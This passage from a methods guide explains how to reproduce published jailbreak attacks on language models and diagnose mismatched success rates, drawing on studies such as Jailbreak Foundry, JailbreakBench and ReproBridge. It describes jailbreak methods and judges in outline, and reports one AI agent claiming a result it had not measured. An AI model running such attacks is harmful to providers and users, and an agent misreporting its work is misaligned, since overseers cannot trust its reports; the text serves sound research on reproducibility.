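Splitting the files into two archives means researchers can't use the dangerous ones as an excuse to withhold the labels. The reason given for withholding the dangerous files is a measured result with a date, so reviewers can question it and readers can tell when it may no longer hold. A statement such as "we withhold the prompts for safety reasons" includes neither a result nor a date.

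The demonstration lets the evaluation committee confirm that the public code runs, but it isn't enough for the reproduced results badge, because the main claim depends on Archive B. Authors who want that badge should ask the committee before submitting whether it will examine private files. At IEEE S&P, they might have to commit to a release date instead of promising to decide later.

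## Repeating a published attack and explaining a mismatch

When a team repeats a published attack and gets a lower success rate, the judge, the target, the attack program or the test cases may differ from the original, and chance may account for part of the gap. The team can separate these explanations by starting with as much of the original material as possible and replacing one part at a time.

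| Step | What is new | What a gap suggests | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rescore the archived responses | The judge's decisions | A changed or badly described judge, or an arithmetic mistake | Complete responses, and the judge's version and prompt |
| 2. Resend the archived prompts to the pinned model | The responses | A changed target or filter, or luck in the original run | The prompts and the target |
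| 3. Regenerate the prompts from the code | The prompts | Luck in the search, missing settings, or changed software | The code, its configuration and the target |
| 4. Reimplement the attack from the paper | The program | A detail missing from the paper, or a bug in either program | A full description and the target |
| 5. Try another model | The target | The attack does not carry over to that model | The code or a full description |

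The team should compare each result with the previous step's result, using the same test cases and number of attempts. Comparing every result with the published figure would again combine the effects of different causes.

### What a gap at each step means

Rescoring takes few resources and doesn't require access to the target. If the archive includes the original labels, the team should compare them case by case, because two sets of labels can give the same total but differ on individual responses. Once the original judge reproduces the published rate, the team can try a judge it trusts more on the same responses. Any difference between the two rates then comes from what each judge counts as success.

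Even a small omission can make rescoring fail. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, one judge rated each response from 1 to 5 on how specific it was and how convincing it was. The method converts both ratings to a scale of 0 to 1 and counts an average above 0.5 as a success. A thesis on the same experiments printed the formula without the conversion. A team that averaged the raw ratings would get at least 1 for every response that wasn't a refusal and count all those responses as successes.

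The archive also has to contain complete responses. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) retried a translation attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4. The original paper had illustrated the attack with a shortened response that appeared to give bomb-making instructions, but the full responses that Souly and colleagues obtained were generally vacuous or incoherent.

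Resending the saved prompts can give a lower success rate than the published one even if the target model has not changed. Many attacks keep trying until the judge accepts a response, then save the prompt that produced it. If the target's responses vary at random, some of those prompts succeeded by luck. Fifty saved prompts that each work 80% of the time would produce only about 40 successes when each is sent once more. If luck can't explain the gap, the tests of model identity described earlier may show whether the target has changed.

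Before regenerating the prompts, the team should run the code as released and keep the result. It can then repair the environment, such as library versions, and only after that the program itself. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) separated the first two stages for 18 papers that used language models to validate software vulnerabilities. Ten completed their workflow as released, and only one more did so after the environment was repaired. A program that runs may still give different results from those published. According to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), only 20% of the code repositories that Olszewski and colleagues tested produced the published results.

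The cause of a mismatch can remain unclear even when the code runs. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI's models and seemed to have complete artefacts. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those could be fully reproduced. One had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages, but in 15 runs Angermeir and colleagues never got above 56%. The original paper had not named a model snapshot, so they had to choose one, and they also had to rebuild the software environment. A difference in either could explain the gap, as could a flaw in the original measurement.

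Reimplementing a published attack often fails because the paper is unclear. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff recalls that ambiguous language, missing steps and missing settings were among the main obstacles. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false or could never be reproduced.

Running the attack on another model tests how widely it works, so a low success rate there does not contradict the original paper. The team should also send the harmful requests without the attack, allowing the same number of attempts. Otherwise it may credit the attack with successes that came from asking repeatedly.

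### What missing artefacts prevent

Replicators need the original responses to rescore them, the original prompts to resend them to the target model, and the attack code to generate prompts again. If only the code is available, they can't tell whether a mismatch comes from the judge, the target or the search. Replicators who have only the paper must first reimplement the attack, which tests everything at once.

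Once a provider withdraws a hosted model, researchers can no longer rerun the attack on it and can only rescore its existing outputs. Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a paper reports that an attack succeeded in 62 of 100 cases against a hosted model. The attack makes up to ten attempts per case and stops at the first success. The model is still available, and a second team works through the sequence.

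| Measurement | Successes in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Published result | 62 |
| Archived responses, rescored | 61 |
| Archived prompts, each sent once | 48 |
| Authors' code, average of five runs | 59 |
| Second team's program, written from the paper | 38 |
| The same program with a missing system prompt added | 57 |
| Authors' code on another model | 12 |
| Unmodified requests on that other model, ten attempts each | 9 |

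The rescored result differs by only one case, so the judge does not explain the mismatch. When the team resends the prompts, 16 cases that had succeeded now fail and three that had failed now succeed. The paired test described earlier gives a p-value of about 0.004, so a split this uneven would be rare if changes in either direction were equally likely. But the original attack had up to ten attempts at each case, and the resent prompt had only one. When the team runs the original code with up to ten attempts per case, the rate returns to 59%, and successful cases need about as many attempts as before. The model has probably not changed much, and the fall to 48% was mostly due to prompts that had originally succeeded by chance in one of several attempts.

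To decide whether 59% matches 62%, the team needs to know how much the result varies between runs. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, use a prediction interval, which estimates where one more run of the same experiment should fall. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is 2.78 for five runs at the 95% level. If the authors' code succeeds in 57, 62, 58, 60 and 58 cases, then m = 59 and s = 2, and the interval is about 53 to 65. The published 62 fits comfortably and the 38 does not. This interval is narrower than the Wilson interval for 59 successes in 100 because every run uses the same cases.

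A wide interval makes a match less informative. In one of the studies that Angermeir and colleagues repeated, the precision of a vulnerability detector ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs, so almost any published figure in that range would have counted as reproduced.

Comparing the two programs shows that the original code sends a system prompt that is missing from the paper. Adding it brings the second team's result to 57%, inside the interval. The attack therefore works about as well as reported, but the paper's description is incomplete. On the other model, the attack does little better than repeating the plain request. A team that had started by writing its own program would have seen 38% instead of the published 62%, and might have blamed a patch or claimed that the published result was exaggerated.

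### Thirty attacks rebuilt by AI agents

Few people used to reimplement attacks because it took so much work. *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. One agent turned the paper into a plan, another wrote the program, and a third checked the program against the plan. The agents could read the original code for 22 of the attacks, though they did not run it, and had only the paper's text for the other eight.

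The study then tested each rebuilt attack under settings as close as possible to those in the original paper. The last two rows of the table are averages calculated from the published rates.

| Difference from the reported success rate | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mean | +0.26 |
| Mean absolute difference | 5.7 |
| Lowest | −16 |
| Highest | +20 |
| Mean for the 22 attacks with code | +2.0 |
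| Mean for the 8 attacks from text alone | −4.5 |

The mean is close to zero because high and low results cancel out. On average, a rebuilt attack missed the reported rate by 5.7 points in one direction or the other. (Three of the differences printed in the paper do not match the rates beside them, and recalculating gives 5.9.)

The procedure also favoured high results. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the reported rate, another agent tried to improve it, and the new version replaced the old one only if its success rate was at least as high. Attacks that exceeded the reported rate by the same margin were not re-examined. On the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, this extra work reduced the average gap from −16.2 points to −7.6. This raised the mean gap across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, from what would have been roughly −1.5.

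A result well above the published one deserves as much scrutiny as one below it, because it can also mean that the rebuilt attack differs from the original. *Jailbreak Foundry* attributes its largest excess over a published result, 20 points, partly to stronger retries, which make the rebuilt attack more persistent than the original.

The conclusion is also limited because the study included only attacks that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench and tested one setting from each paper. It did not cover attacks that use images or need access to a model's internal calculations. GPT-4o replaced the original judge when that judge was unavailable or impractical, including for three attacks that people had originally scored. For those attacks, a gap between the published and repeated results could come from the change of judge as well as the program.

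In a direct comparison on five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% when the agents had only the text and 86.3% when they also had the code. The original papers had reported an average of 77.0%. Code therefore made the rebuilt attacks stronger but brought the average hardly any closer to the published one. It added about five points for two fairly simple attacks and 48.6 points for one with elaborate supporting software. The five are not a typical sample, because the study chose some of them for having the largest excesses.

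Matching success rates also do not prove that two programs carry out the same attack. The *Jailbreak Foundry* conference slides describe a few closer checks. Four attacks were manually audited on eight criteria, and all passed, scoring from 12 to 16 out of 16. For another attack, the original and rebuilt versions had the same outcome in each of three cases, although one case took two extra rewrites. These checks are encouraging but cover only a few of the 30 programs.

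Still, the eight attacks rebuilt from text alone show why withholding code offers little protection when the paper describes the attack fully.

### When the test cases and the judge change together

A mismatch is hard to explain when several parts of the experiment have changed at once. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, reports a lower success rate for the GCG attack than earlier work did. They think the main reasons are their harder test cases and more conservative judge, but their overall figures don't separate the two effects.

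Their results by source give some indication of whether the new cases were much harder. If they were, GCG should have done clearly better on the 18 of the 100 test cases that come from AdvBench, the collection published with GCG.

| Target | GCG success on the 18 AdvBench cases | GCG success on the 55 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 47% |
| Llama 2 | 6% | 2% |
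| GPT-4 | 0% | 2% |

The differences are small, so harder cases are a less convincing explanation, but 18 cases are too few to be sure. The 6% for Llama 2 comes from a single success, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Chao and colleagues also picked cases that were distinct and achievable, so their 18 may not be typical of AdvBench. Other changes, such as the 150-token limit on responses, could also have contributed.

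Scoring both the old and the new cases with both judges would separate the effect of changing the cases from the effect of changing the judge. The earlier work reports the rate for the old cases with the old judge, and JailbreakBench reports the rate for the new cases with the new judge. Anyone could also apply the old judge to JailbreakBench's archived responses. If that brought the rate back to roughly its earlier level, the judge would be the likely cause. Scoring the old cases with the new judge would require the original responses or a new run of the attack on those cases.

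### Keeping what a reproducer had to work out

A team that repeats an experiment often spends days finding a compatible library or guessing a missing setting. If it publishes only the final number, the next team has to do the same work again. In *ReproBridge*, published in November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether preserving these discoveries makes later attempts more successful. Their improved artefact has four parts:

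- repaired code
- instructions for setting up the software and data
- a script that starts each experiment and collects its result
- a guide that explains every decision and repair

For each gap in the paper, the guide records where it occurs, how and why the reproducer filled it, how sensitive the result is to that choice, and which results it affects. In the invented example, an entry might read: "The paper gives no system prompt, but the code sends one. We used it. Without it, successes fall from 57 to 38. This affects the main result." A separate list of changes distinguishes fixes that make the code run from corrections to what it calculates.

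Four AI models tried to reproduce 1,029 results from 36 ICML 2026 papers. Their average success rate was 76.4% with the original code and 92.6% with the improved artefacts. The weakest model gained 23.2 percentage points and the strongest 5.5, so better artefacts partly made up for less capable models. Even untidy code, scripts and logs left over from an earlier attempt are worth publishing. In a smaller test, they raised the success rate from 73.9% to 81.2%, while the full artefact raised it to 93.0%.

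Wang and colleagues kept only the results that human reproducers had already matched, about 70% of those they considered, so these rates do not describe ICML papers in general. They also excluded papers that needed closed models, so the study does not cover the difficulties of a hosted target. The guide can also pass on a mistake. Across all four models, 136 attempts succeeded with the original code but failed with the improved artefact, while the reverse happened in 813.

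The study also found that an agent can report a matching number without having measured it. One agent timed a process at 32.5 seconds but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full data set. Human reviewers checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid, eight of which the main automatic auditor had missed. A team that lets agents repeat an attack should therefore trace every claimed success to a saved response.

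When a paper and its code disagree, *ReproBridge* follows the paper and records the conflict. Running both the paper's version and the code's version is better for explaining a mismatch in an attack's success rate, since the code probably produced the published number. A complete guide to reproducing a dangerous attack makes the attack easier to run, so authors should restrict the guide in the same way as the code.

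### Reporting a failed replication

Before attributing a mismatch to the original paper, replicators should test their set-up with an attack known to work on the same target. If that attack also fails, the fault is probably in their software or their access to the model.

Contacting the original authors often helps. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a study in which reproducers succeeded 85% of the time when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to answer, so their help may not explain the whole difference. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to contact the original authors because their help could have biased an independent attempt.

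Replicators can combine the benefits of both approaches by finishing their independent attempt and saving a dated copy of the results before they write to the authors. They should send their logs and ask specific questions, such as which system prompt the authors used. Thirty days is a reasonable time to wait for a reply. The report should list results from before and after the reply separately, and the replicators should offer to publish the authors' response alongside their own findings.

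The conclusion should go no further than the evidence.

| What happened | Fair conclusion |
|---|---|
| The provider had withdrawn the target | Nobody could test the original rate by rerunning the attack |
| The attack did worse on a newer snapshot | It is less effective on that snapshot |
| A different judge gave the saved responses a lower rate | The published rate depends on the judge |
| The authors' code worked but a new implementation did not | The paper may omit something, or the new program may have a bug |
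| The authors' code gave a much lower rate in repeated runs on the same, apparently unchanged model | The published rate did not reproduce |

Only the last row is strong evidence against the published rate, and even that does not show misconduct. Angermeir and colleagues state that they do not mean to criticise individual researchers. Replicators should publish their own settings, labels and number of runs so that others can check the failure too. If their attempt produces new working prompts, they have to decide what to release and whom to notify, as the original authors did.

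Finding somewhere to publish may be difficult now that USENIX Security has dropped its replication category. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that the machine learning community verify code after publication and give credit for the work, through a scheme partly modelled on existing badges. Until something like that exists, replicators can deposit their report in a permanent archive and ask the original authors to link to it. A report on the invented example might read:

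> We ran the authors' code five times against the model named in the paper. The attack succeeded in 57 to 62 of 100 cases, consistent with the published 62. Our own implementation, written from the paper alone, succeeded in 38. We sent the authors our logs on 2 November 2026, and on 9 November they confirmed that the paper omits a system prompt. With that prompt, our implementation succeeded in 57 cases. The attack's success rate on this model is reproducible, but the published description is not enough to rebuild the attack. On a second model, the attack succeeded in 12 cases and unmodified requests succeeded in 9.
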